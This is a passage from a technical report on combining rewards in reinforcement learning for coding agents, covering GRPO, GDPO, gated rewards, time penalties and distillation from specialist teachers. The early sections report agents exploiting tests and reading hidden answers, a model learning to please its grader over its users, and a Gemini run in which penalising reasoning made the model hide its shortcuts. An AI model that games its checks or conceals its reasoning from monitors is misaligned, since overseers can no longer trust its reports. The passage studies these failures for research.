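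The exploit rate depended as much on the environment as on the model. When Thaman restricted file access and checked the steps more strictly, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and task success barely changed.

### Learning to please the grader

Besides specific tricks, a policy could learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and providing it. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. They then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more.

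This matters for preference rewards as well as tests. If a policy has learned to look for what the grader rewards, adding a rubric judge for honesty gives it another grader to satisfy. It may behave honestly when the context suggests that judge will score it, and differently otherwise. The experiment covers one run, and the lack of safety training makes it a poor guide to a finished product. But it suggests that a good score from the training judge doesn't establish that a model is honest when nobody is grading.

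### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

Many of the checks described above depend on the model's written reasoning, where agents often discuss a shortcut before taking it. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit justification. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the reasoning as well.

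Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a great improvement, though much of it came from the model mentioning its shortcuts less often. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

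The monitors that penalise the use of a forbidden command carry less of this risk because they act on what the agent did. Some risk remains because the same network produces the reasoning and the actions, so pressure on one can affect the other. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra became better at controlling its written reasoning during reinforcement learning, although the company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on that reasoning. It has not found the cause.

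### Evidence that test rewards can leave safety intact

At least one study has found no loss of safety from training on checkable results. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), Cho, Song and colleagues trained models with RLVR and tested them on five sets of adversarial safety prompts. Reasoning improved, and safety stayed the same or got better. The researchers also derived a limit on how far safety can drift under a KL penalty, and conditions under which it doesn't drift at all.

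A simple calculation shows how that can happen. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each rollout by exp(reward / β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. For a test reward of 1 or 0, passing rollouts gain a factor of w = exp(1 / β) over failing ones. If a share p of the reference model's rollouts pass, and unsafe behaviour occurs in a share a of the passing rollouts and a share b of the failing ones, then

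new unsafe share = (p × w × a + (1 − p) × b) / (p × w + (1 − p))

If p = 0.5 and β = 0.5, w is about 7.4. If 2% of both passing and failing rollouts are unsafe, the overall unsafe share is still 2% after training. If the unsafe share is 3% among passing rollouts and 1% among failing ones, the overall share rises from 2% to about 2.8%. If those two figures are reversed, it falls to about 1.2%.

So a test reward should have little effect on behaviour that has no bearing on passing. A plausible example is refusing a malicious chat request, the kind of behaviour most safety benchmarks measure. Bypassing an access control or reading the answers from a hidden file helps an agent pass, so the reward encourages it. This may explain why RLVR can look harmless on safety prompts and harmful in studies of agents. However, the calculation treats each rollout separately. Anthropic's experiment showed that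 behaviour learned on one kind of task can spread to others, which no formula of this kind captures.

Other stages of training may also matter more than reinforcement learning. In an informal research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The team had not expected this and cautions that it may not apply to other model families or later versions of Gemini.

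Research on whether models admit ignorance supports the same conclusion. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that DeepSeek-V3 left 480 factual questions unanswered and R1 only 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions that both attempted (34.6% against 27.5%), and its stated confidence was closer to its actual accuracy. But it was only modestly accurate on the additional questions it attempted, so some of its new answers replaced an honest "I don't know" with a confident error.

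The same change appeared without reinforcement learning. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model left 1,136 questions unanswered, compared with 102 for a version fine-tuned on reasoning examples and 103 for a version trained by reinforcement learning. Neither version was more accurate than the original on shared questions. Tu and colleagues conclude that such side effects are neither inevitable under RLVR nor unique to it. However, the fine-tuning examples came from R1, so the smaller model may have imitated a habit that R1 had learned from its rewards.

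## Adding the scores together: conflicts, normalisation and gates

By the end of a rollout, a developer may have a test result, a style score, a score for the final message and a count of the tokens the agent used. GRPO needs one advantage for the whole rollout, so developers usually combine the scores into a weighted sum first:

reward = test result + a × style + b × communication − c × length

The weights a, b and c determine how much of a gain in one score offsets a loss in another. If style scores run from 0 to 1 and a is 0.1, perfect style adds only 0.1 to the reward, while passing the tests adds 1. Training can still sacrifice a little correctness for better style. A habit that raises the style score by 0.5 adds 0.05 to the reward, so it raises the average reward as long as it lowers the chance of passing by less than 5 percentage points.

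### Three conflicts

An agent that reruns every test after each edit catches more faults but keeps the user waiting. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes this conflict in a model that looks for bugs in a programmer's latest changes. When the developers rewarded accuracy and speed together from the start, the model tended to become very fast but shallow, missing real bugs. Adding the penalty for slowness in a later stage of training worked better. At first the model got faster with almost no loss of accuracy. Then accuracy began to fall more noticeably, and the developers chose a stopping point that suited the product.

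A complete fix can also conflict with a small change. The export command in the calendar program lacks a check, and the import command may lack it too. An agent that repairs both prevents a second bug report, but it also edits code the user never mentioned. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists succinctness among the things Cursor rewards and describes good agents as making the minimal changes a task needs. Cognition moved its benchmark, FrontierCode, towards completeness. The reference solutions in version 2.0 change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, partly because the tasks are larger. A penalty on changed lines discourages the import repair whether or not the maintainer would want it.

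The third conflict is between acting and asking. Suppose an agent that fixes the empty export without asking has a 60% chance of choosing what the hidden test expects, so its average reward is 0.6. If a simulated user answers questions during training, asking first might raise this to 0.95, and asking is then better if the penalty for interrupting is below 0.35. If nobody answers, a question leads to no fix and earns 0, so the agent learns to guess from the test reward. Cursor had the opposite problem with Composer, which avoided penalties for bad edits by asking too many questions.

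### Choosing the weights

Feng and colleagues derived two of their weights from a measure they wanted to improve. It combines precision, the share of reported bugs that are real, with recall, the share of real bugs that the model reports. They chose a version that emphasises precision, because testers had complained about false alarms:

F = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

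This formula applies to averages over the whole dataset, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for each rollout. Feng and colleagues therefore approximated the curve with a straight line near the model's starting point, which gave a reward of ½ × precision + recall.

Recall has the larger weight here even though F favours precision. Under F's formula, the weight on precision near any given point should be 4 × (recall / precision)² times the weight on recall. This multiplier is ½ when recall is about 35% of precision, so the model probably started with low recall and had more to gain from improving it. The correct weights change as recall improves, but Feng and colleagues kept theirs fixed because the slopes changed little during the run.

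Careful weights are of little use, however, if a later step in the algorithm cancels them.

### How GRPO can cancel a weight

Suppose four rollouts on the calendar bug all pass, and a rubric judge gives them style scores of 0.80, 0.82, 0.78 and 0.80. With a style weight of 0.1, their rewards are 1.080, 1.082, 1.078 and 1.080. The mean is 1.080 and the standard deviation is about 0.0014, so GRPO gives them advantages of 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0.

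In a group where two of four rollouts pass and style is equal, passing rollouts get an advantage of +1 and failing ones get −1. A style difference of 0.02, which could easily be noise in the judge, therefore affects the policy more than the difference between working and broken code. A smaller style weight, such as 0.001, doesn't help, because the differences in reward and the standard deviation both shrink a hundredfold and the advantages stay the same.

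The same style difference has almost no effect in a group with mixed test results, because the standard deviation there is about 0.5 and a reward difference of 0.002 changes the advantage by only 0.004. The influence of style therefore depends on how many rollouts pass. If each rollout passes 90% of the time, 66% of groups of four consist entirely of passes. Style therefore has a growing influence on training as the policy improves, even if its weight stays the same.

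Cursor cites this problem as its reason for not dividing by the standard deviation when training Composer 2. It says small behavioural differences would get "massively upweighted" in groups where every rollout is equally correct. Without the division, the four rollouts have advantages of 0, +0.002, −0.002 and 0, while passing and failing rollouts in the mixed group have advantages of +0.5 and −0.5.

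Groups in which every rollout passes are still worth learning from, and Shum and colleagues improved their results with a learned score that mainly separated rollouts with the same test result. The difficulty is weighting such a score according to its importance and reliability.

### Normalising each reward separately

NVIDIA's *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a different remedy, which is to keep the division but apply it to each reward before adding them. The paper's starting point is that GRPO loses information. Suppose a task has two rewards, each 0 or 1, and the policy attempts it twice. The table shows the advantages of the worse and better rollouts.

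| Rewards the two rollouts earn | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither / one | −1, +1 | −0.5, +0.5 | −1, +1 |
| Neither / both | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |
| One / both | −1, +1 | −0.5, +0.5 | −1, +1 |

GRPO treats all three cases alike, so a rollout that earns both rewards gets no more credit than one that earns a single reward. GDPO gives it twice as much credit. Liu and colleagues use a slightly different standard deviation, so their published figures for GRPO and GDPO are about 0.71 times those above. Not dividing by the standard deviation also restores the distinction in this small case, but they calculate that this preserves far fewer distinctions than GDPO when there are more rollouts or rewards.

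For the four calendar rollouts, GDPO works as follows:

1. All four test results are 1, so each differs from the mean by 0 and the test reward contributes nothing. A small constant in the denominator prevents a division by zero.
2. The style scores have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.014, so their normalised values are 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0.
3. GDPO applies the weight of 0.1 after this normalisation, which gives 0, +0.14, −0.14 and 0.
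4. Finally, it subtracts the mean of these sums over the whole batch of tasks and divides by their standard deviation.

The last step rescales every task in the batch by the same factor, so the style difference still has about a seventh as much influence as a pass or fail has in a mixed group. Style dominates the update again only if nearly every group in the batch has identical test results. Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed to converge without this step.

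| Method | Advantage for a style score 0.02 above average | Advantage for passing when two of four pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| GDPO, before the batch step | 0.14 | 1 | 0.14 |

GDPO also helps when two rewards conflict. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which applies GDPO to questions about images, points out that conflicting rewards can cancel in the sum. The standard deviation then becomes tiny, and GRPO magnifies the remaining noise. In the invented example below, four passing rollouts each get one score for how complete the fix is and another for how small the change is.

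| Completeness | Smallness | Sum | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 | −0.58 | −0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.61 | 1.41 | +1.73 | +0.04 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.40 | −0.58 | −0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.40 | −0.58 | 0.00 |

GRPO strongly reinforces the second rollout because its total is 0.01 higher. GDPO gives all four rollouts almost no signal, which is reasonable if completeness and smallness matter equally. But GDPO doesn't resolve the conflict, because someone still has to decide which quality matters more.

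GDPO cannot always find a difference in such cases, although Liu and colleagues suggest that it can. In their example, two of three rollouts earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. With equal weights, the two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so they add up to zero for each rollout, giving the same zero advantages as GRPO. Liu and colleagues expect GDPO to produce non-zero advantages here.

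### Results with GDPO

Liu and colleagues first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct. The other was 1 if the output had the required layout and 0 if not. These are averages over five runs:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.88 | 4.74 |
| GRPO | 30.18 | 76.33 |
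| GRPO without the division | 29.26 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.81 | 80.66 |

Without the division, the model never learned the format, probably because the correctness reward had a range of 6 and the format reward a range of only 1. GRPO's division enlarges the format reward whenever the calls are equally correct, which is the effect Cursor wanted to avoid. It helps here because the format check is exact and the difference it finds is real, whereas a small difference in a judge's style score may mean nothing. A larger weight on format might also have worked without the division.

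The coding experiment used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and 24,000 programming problems. The first reward was the share of tests a program passed, and the second was 1 if the response was short enough and passed every test. Some runs added a third reward for code that compiled and ran without errors. The table gives averages over four benchmarks, in percent.

| Measure | Before training | Two rewards, GRPO | Two rewards, GDPO | Three rewards, GRPO | Three rewards, GDPO |
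|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 37.5 | 60.9 | 63.4 | 61.9 | 62.0 |
| Responses over the length limit | 79.4 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 15.5 | 12.1 |
| Programs with errors | 34.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 | 14.2 | 12.8 |

With two rewards, GDPO passed more tests on every benchmark, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. With three, the pass rates were almost equal, but GDPO had fewer long responses and fewer errors. Under GDPO, adding the third reward reduced errors by almost 7 points but also lowered the pass rate by 1.4 points. The third reward gives credit to any program that runs without errors, and such a program can still give wrong answers.

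None of these rewards came from a judge. Studies outside coding have tested GDPO with less exact rewards:

- *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combined a Bradley–Terry preference score with a pass-or-fail checklist for image generation. Training on either reward alone made the other score worse, while GDPO improved both.
- Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, used GDPO with graded scores for the accuracy, coverage and language of image captions, and report better results than with GRPO.
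- *Two is better than one* (2026) changed only the order of normalising and adding in a small language model's training. Accuracy held its peak when the rewards were normalised separately and drifted down when they were added first.

Verma (2026), however, tried four times in *What Broke & Why* to train a small search agent with separate normalisation, and none of the attempts did better than a reward that depended on correctness. These were low-budget runs by one author, but the agent used tools over several turns, which makes it closer to a coding agent than a caption writer is.

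### How far Cursor and NVIDIA agree

Both companies reject dividing the summed reward by its standard deviation. Cursor's method preserves the size of each difference, so a gap of 0.02 in style has a tenth of the effect of a gap of 0.2. GDPO instead preserves the weights between rewards and scales the differences within each group to about the same size. If the four style scores had been 0.60, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.60, GDPO would have given the same advantages as it did for the scores between 0.78 and 0.82.

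GDPO therefore solves only part of Cursor's problem. It reduces the influence of a trivial style difference from 1.41 to 0.14, which is still much larger than Cursor's 0.002. But Cursor's method requires developers to set weights that suit the raw scale of every reward, and the tool-calling experiment shows that this can fail badly. Cursor has published neither its weights nor a comparison with GDPO.

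A developer could combine the two ideas by dividing each reward by its typical spread over many tasks, instead of its spread within one group. If style scores usually have a standard deviation of 0.15, a difference of 0.02 becomes 0.13, or 0.013 after applying the weight of 0.1. This puts the rewards on a common scale and keeps small differences small. The method needs testing, but it seems a better starting point than GDPO for a noisy judge. Separate normalisation within each group suits exact checks such as format.

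### Gated rewards

Normalisation can't prevent a policy from improving on an easy reward at the expense of a hard one. When Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics with rewards for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens, the models reached nearly the maximum reward for length within about 100 steps. Correctness fell during the same period, under both GRPO and GDPO.

When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of AIME answers over the length limit changed surprisingly little, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The effect was clear only at 0.25. They then tried a gated reward, in which a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct.

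A gate can work where a lower weight fails. For example, suppose the model solves a hard problem 20% of the time with a long answer and 5% of the time with a short one.

| Reward for length | Average reward, long answer | Average reward, short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 1, no gate | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| Weight 0.5, no gate | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Weight 1, gated on correctness | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Without the gate, a short wrong answer scores higher than a long, serious attempt under either weight. The gate rewards brevity only when the answer is right, which makes the long attempt the better choice.

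The results on AIME for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model follow this pattern:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Answers over the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7 | 12.3 |

The gate raised GDPO's accuracy by 4.6 points but also led to more long answers. On four other mathematics benchmarks, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.9, so the benefit was largest on the hardest problems. Weights also became more useful with the gate, since lowering the length weight now steadily increased the share of long answers. The coding runs all used a gate, so they don't show its effect.

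For a coding agent, the corresponding reward is:

reward = test result × (1 + a × style)

The drawback of a gate is that failed attempts give no style signal. If the policy passes a difficult task 5% of the time, the other 95% of its attempts teach it nothing about writing readable code or clear messages, even though users also have to read unsuccessful work. A gate also inherits the tests' errors, so it gives the style bonus to tidy code that passes by cheating and gives nothing to tidy, correct code that the tests wrongly reject. Gates suit bonuses better than safety penalties, because an agent that deletes a user's files should lose reward whether or not its code works.

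A gate doesn't fix GRPO's normalisation either. All four calendar rollouts pass the tests, so the gate is open for each and their advantages are still 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0.

Other conditions can serve as gates, such as the valid tool calls that Liu and colleagues at Snowflake required in *Arctic-SWE*. For captions, Ye, Saveris and colleagues counted the language score only if the caption's length was within a set range relative to a reference caption. They preferred this to a steady length penalty, which would push the model towards the reference length before it had explored alternatives. A coding version could count the style score only if the size of a change is within a generous range of the project's own fix. This would discourage sprawling changes without penalising every extra line, but it would need a way to recognise a complete fix that is larger for good reason.

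### Paying for time

Time is hard to gate in this way because users have to wait even when the agent fails. Cursor and Cognition both subtract a time penalty, but their penalty functions have different shapes.

Composer 2's curved penalty rises more slowly as a rollout gets longer. With the constants from the earlier example, one more unit of effort (a weighted sum of tokens, tool calls and turns) adds 0.47 to the penalty after 3 units but only 0.10 after 99.

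This design depends on Cursor's decision not to divide by the standard deviation. Suppose two passing rollouts on an easy task use 3 and 4 units of effort, and two on a hard task use 99 and 100. If GRPO divided by each group's standard deviation, the shorter rollout would get +1 and the longer one −1 on both tasks, and the difference between 0.47 and 0.10 would disappear.

Cursor also removed a less obvious effect of length. The original GRPO formula averages over the tokens in each rollout, so it penalises each token in a failed rollout of 10,000 tokens only a tenth as much as each token in a failed rollout of 1,000. Following earlier research, Cursor dropped this averaging because it biases the length of the policy's outputs.

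Cognition uses a straight-line penalty for SWE-2, which lets users choose how much effort the model puts in:

R = S − λC

Here S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, C is the cost of the rollout, and λ has a separate value for each effort level. Cognition sets λ to the slope of the original model's curve of performance against cost at that level. If spending another $0.20 per task at medium effort would raise the success rate by 2 percentage points, the slope is 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1 per dollar. With λ = 0.1, a successful rollout gets a reward of 0.9 if it costs $1 and 0.7 if it costs $3, while a failed rollout that costs $1 gets −0.1.

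The slope is a natural choice for λ because it preserves the original balance between success and spending. At medium effort, the extra $0.20 would raise both success and the penalty by 0.02, so the model gains by using the same amount better rather than by simply spending more or less. At a higher effort level, where another dollar might add only 1 percentage point of success, λ would be 0.01, and the lower penalty would allow a longer search.

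Unlike a gated bonus, this penalty also applies to failed attempts. If every attempt at a hard task fails, the cheapest attempt gets the highest reward, so training favours giving up early. That saves money on hopeless tasks but could teach the model to abandon difficult ones, much as SWE-Check learned to be fast and shallow.

Cognition reports that SWE-2 at medium effort costs 81% less per task than SWE-1.7 on FrontierCode 1.1 and scores higher. It also starts editing sooner: the median number of steps before the first substantive edit fell from 48 with SWE-1.7 to 18. The two models have different base models and training data, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the penalty. SWE-2 also improved on its base model, Kimi K3, across the whole curve of performance against cost, which is closer to what the penalty is meant to achieve.

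### When an added reward helps

Two studies from 2026 tested extra rewards in coding and got different results. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which write a program by gradually filling in masked tokens rather than working from left to right. Besides test results, they rewarded a readable output format, valid syntax, similarity to a reference solution, and high scores from Pylint, which checks Python code for likely errors and poor style without running it. They used these rewards separately and in combination.

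With hard training problems, the combinations did not consistently improve results on LiveCodeBench. Some made programs much longer without making them more accurate. With training problems of medium difficulty, combinations gave the best scores on both LiveCodeBench and MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises.

Training on hard problems with Pylint scores alone worked surprisingly well. One model, DiffuCoder, solved 67.1% of HumanEval, another set of short Python exercises, after training on Pylint scores, compared with 53.9% after training on tests. The model rarely passed the tests on the hard problems, so it learned little from test results. Pylint scores still differed between better and worse failures, and a gate on passing would remove that signal. But on LiveCodeBench, DiffuCoder scored only 0.6 points higher with Pylint than with tests, and the second model, Dream-Coder, scored just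 4.0% with Pylint, compared with 8.1% when trained only to produce the right format.

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, had more success by rewarding the tests a coding agent writes for its own fix. They made faulty variants of the agent's code and checked whether its tests caught them. For the calendar fix, one variant might write a blank file and another might print the header twice. A test that only checks whether the program crashes would miss both.

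Their reward is:

reward = 3 × correct fix + 1 × test quality + 0.4 × edit placement + 0.2 × process

The last two terms reward editing in a sensible place and reproducing the bug first. Test quality ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, and the other terms from 0 to 1. The lowest reward for a correct fix is therefore 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, while the highest for an incorrect one is 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.1. Every correct fix outranks every incorrect one, but a failed attempt can earn credit for a good test, which avoids the main drawback of a strict gate. The last two terms count only if the fix is correct or the test-quality score is positive, which is a looser gate.

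Mohsin and colleagues trained the same starting model with each of several rewards and compared the results on 270 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Test precision is the share of correct fixes among those the agent's tests accepted.

| Reward | Issues solved on the first try (%) | Test precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.2 | 26.8 |
| Correct fix only | 39.6 | 28.5 |
| Test quality added | 40.7 | 38.4 |
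| Extra credit for the checks that catch faults | 43.0 | 41.7 |

Adding test quality to the reward greatly improved the agent's tests but raised the share of solved issues by only 1.1 points, or about three issues. The larger gain came from the final version, which gives extra credit to the tokens of each check that catches a faulty variant. Removing the gate on the smaller terms lowered the result by 1.9 points, which is modest evidence that gates help when training coding agents.

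The added reward in this study measures something that helps the agent find correct fixes, and running code can confirm it. Even with such a closely related reward, the balance mattered. When Mohsin and colleagues lowered the weight on correct fixes, test precision rose to 43.2%, but the share of issues solved fell to 38.9%, lower than when they rewarded correct fixes alone. Results for a judged style score could be weaker, because readable code isn't necessarily more likely to pass.

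## Keeping the rewards apart: by prompt, by stage, by model and by step

Weights, normalisation and gates deal with problems that come from adding several rewards for the same rollout. A developer can also avoid adding them by using each reward on different prompts, in different stages of training, in different models, or at particular steps of a rollout. Recent models often combine two or more of these methods.

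### Different rewards for different prompts

A single run can use test rewards for coding tasks and preference rewards for requests for advice, as in the last 400 steps of DeepSeek-R1's training. GRPO makes this easy because it compares a rollout only with other attempts at the same prompt. It never compares the test result for a calendar fix with a judge's score for a travel plan, so the two scales don't need to match.

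The balance between the rewards now depends on the mix of prompts, and it can shift during training even if the developer changes nothing. Suppose a batch has 80 coding prompts and 20 open-ended ones, with a group of four attempts at each. Once the policy passes 90% of its coding attempts, all four attempts pass in about 66% of the coding groups. Those groups give no signal, so only about 28 coding groups still do. A judge's scores nearly always differ a little within a group, so all 20 open-ended groups still give a signal. The ratio of coding to open-ended groups that give a signal has fallen from 4 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1.

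DeepSeek combined reasoning, agent and alignment training in one stage for its V3.2 model. Willison (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, reports, quoting the laboratory, that the model learned from data specialist models had produced for all three, then went through thousands of steps of further reinforcement learning. A Korean review, also titled *DeepSeek-V3.2*, explains that DeepSeek merged the three because training on them in sequence can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses one ability while it gains the next.

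Mixing seems to work well when all the rewards measure correctness. For *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese laboratory Z.ai trained the model on mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools in one stage, in roughly equal shares. Each domain had its own judge models or checking programs, which all gave pass-or-fail rewards. Z.ai reports steady gains in all four domains.

Even when different kinds of prompts have separate rewards, habits can spread from one kind to another because all the prompts train the same weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American AI company Reflection, describes such a case. In some training tasks, a simulated customer left out details, so the agent had to ask for them. After training on these tasks, the model also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection corrected this with two graders that reduced the preference reward,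 one for needless additions, such as follow-up questions, and the other for withheld content, such as asking for clarification instead of answering.

The larger drawback for a coding assistant is that coding prompts get no preference signal. Change A and change B both stop the calendar crash, so they receive the same reward, and the policy learns to prefer A only if good habits learned on the open-ended prompts happen to carry over to coding.

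### One kind of training after another

Other developers have followed DeepSeek-R1's sequence, which puts reasoning first and preferences near the end. Lambert notes that Alibaba used it for the larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi for MiMo 7B. Z.ai's GLM-5 has a longer sequence, with a reasoning stage after fine-tuning, then a stage of agent tasks that includes more than 10,000 real software engineering environments, and then a general stage for correctness, tone and writing quality. The general stage combines fixed rules, reward models and language-model judges. It also uses answers by human experts as examples of style, because models trained only on model-written answers tend to become wordy and formulaic.

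A model can forget a skill it learned in an earlier stage because the reward in a later stage doesn't measure that skill. If a change to the weights improves the tone of the model's messages but slightly damages its debugging, a stage that scores only messages will reinforce the change. A KL penalty limits such damage, but Z.ai dropped the penalty in the reasoning stage to speed up learning.

Z.ai repairs the damage at the end with what it calls cross-stage distillation. The final checkpoints of earlier stages become teachers, and the model attempts prompts from the stage each teacher came from. Every token it writes then gets its own advantage:

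advantage of a token = log(teacher's probability / model's probability)

If the model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is log(3) = +1.10, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it only 0.02, the advantage is −2.30. Each attempt is compared with a teacher rather than with other attempts, so one rollout per prompt is enough, whereas the reasoning stage used 32. The teachers already exist, so they need no extra training.

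Z.ai doesn't report how much ability its model had lost before this repair. Figures on forgetting from other projects are mixed:

- In *DeepSeek-R1*, one judged benchmark fell during the first reinforcement learning stage and the other rose.
- One of Reflection's runs trained only on mathematics, science and competitive programming for about a quarter of its length, then only on software engineering for another 13%. Software engineering scores held steady in the first of these phases, and science and coding scores did not fall in the second.
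- *Agentic-OPD* (2026) cites "temporal forgetting" scores of 6.4% to 56.1% for mathematical reasoning. This is the share of problems that some earlier checkpoint solved but the final one did not.

The last range measures forgetting within a run, and luck can inflate it. Suppose a model's ability never changes, and it has a 2% chance of solving a problem at each checkpoint. Over 100 checkpoints, the number that *Agentic-OPD* saves in its detailed experiment on search tasks, the problem has about an 85% chance of counting as forgotten. Reflection's figures are better evidence about stages, and they suggest that training on one kind of checkable task does little harm to performance on another. They don't cover a switch from tests to preferences, for which the clearest warning is still DeepSeek's plot of Codeforces scores falling during preference training.

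### Training specialists and merging them

Another way to prevent one kind of training from undoing another is to give each its own copy of the model. *Kimi K3* (2026) presents an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that Moonshot trained nine teachers, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort, then merged them into one student by multi-teacher on-policy distillation. This works much like Z.ai's repair stage, except that the student usually starts as a fine-tuned model that has not yet specialised. Each of the student's attempts goes to the teacher for that kind of task.

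Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives the most detailed results for this method. Xiaomi trained separate teachers for coding, search, mathematics, safety and other areas. The coding teacher learned from unit tests on about 120,000 tasks, while judges with rubrics scored helpfulness and safety. The table shows some of the scores before and after the merge. Where no specialist did better than the student's starting version, that version served as the best teacher.

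| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service with tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the student made up 5.6 of the 6.4 points between its starting score and the coding teacher's. On BrowseComp, it made up less than a third of the gap. Its creative writing score, which a judge assigns, fell by 3.9 points. Xiaomi introduced the method to end the "see-saw" in which one skill improves as another declines, and states that the student keeps the strongest teacher's performance in every domain. Its table supports this for coding and mathematics but not for writing or web research.

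DeepSeek changed its approach again for its next major model, completely replacing the mixed stage of reinforcement learning with distillation from more than ten specialists. The rest of the pipeline described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is almost the same as V3.2's. DeepSeek says the change largely avoids the loss of performance that mixed training often causes. It gives no figures with this claim, so readers can't tell how large the loss was in V3.2 or whether the conflicting rewards were tests and preferences.

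Laboratories disagree about whether to use test results during the merge. Xiaomi by default adds an outcome reward to the teacher's signal:

advantage = log(teacher's probability / student's probability) + α × advantage from the outcome reward

This brings back a weighted sum, with weight α. For *Motif 3* (2026), the developers merged seven specialists into one model and turned off grading by the environment, so the student learns only from its teachers. In the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), matching the teachers is also the whole objective. Without test results, the merge can't correct a teacher that learned to cheat, and the student may copy the cheating.

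### One teacher for tests and one for preferences

Of the systems in this report, Reflection's Beam comes closest to dividing test-based and preference rewards between two models. Its agentic teacher learned from nearly a million tasks with checkable results, including software engineering tasks. Its alignment teacher learned from a mixture of programmatic checks, rubrics and a preference judge.

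Separate teachers let Reflection train at two different speeds. People rated the latest alignment checkpoints every two weeks, on 200 to 300 prompts. At first the raters cared most about completeness, but as the answers improved, they cared more about whether an answer stayed on the subject. Reflection adjusted its evaluation judge accordingly. An early version of the preference training peaked and then collapsed because the policy had learned to exploit its judge. In a joint run, such a collapse could have damaged the coding ability too, but with two teachers, Reflection could revise one without changing the other.

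The conflict between the rewards returns when the teachers are merged. Reflection sends some kinds of task to one teacher, but where both have something to offer, it picks a teacher at random for each rollout. The chance of picking the agentic teacher is r. For a given context, the student that best fits both teachers has probabilities proportional to

(agentic teacher's probability)^r × (alignment teacher's probability)^(1 − r)

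Suppose the final message about the calendar bug can begin with "Fixed" or with the cause of the crash. The agentic teacher gives these openings probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the alignment teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. If r = 0.5, the products are 0.28 and 0.42, so the ideal student starts with the cause 60% of the time. If r = 0.9, it does so only about 26% of the time. Choosing r is therefore another way to decide how much the preference reward counts. *DeepSeek-V4* has a similar set of weights, one for each teacher.

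This choice is easy to overlook when every coding prompt goes to a coding specialist. If that specialist learned only from tests, the merged model will copy its style as well as its skill. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) identifies the same open decisions across several such systems: which teacher to use, how much weight to give it, and what to do when teachers conflict.

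### What merging costs

The developer has to train all the specialists and then run them as teachers during the merge. *Motif 3* uses only the teacher's probability for the token the student chose, which takes fairly little compute. DeepSeek found that this method gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable, so DeepSeek compares the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary, about 128,000 at each position.

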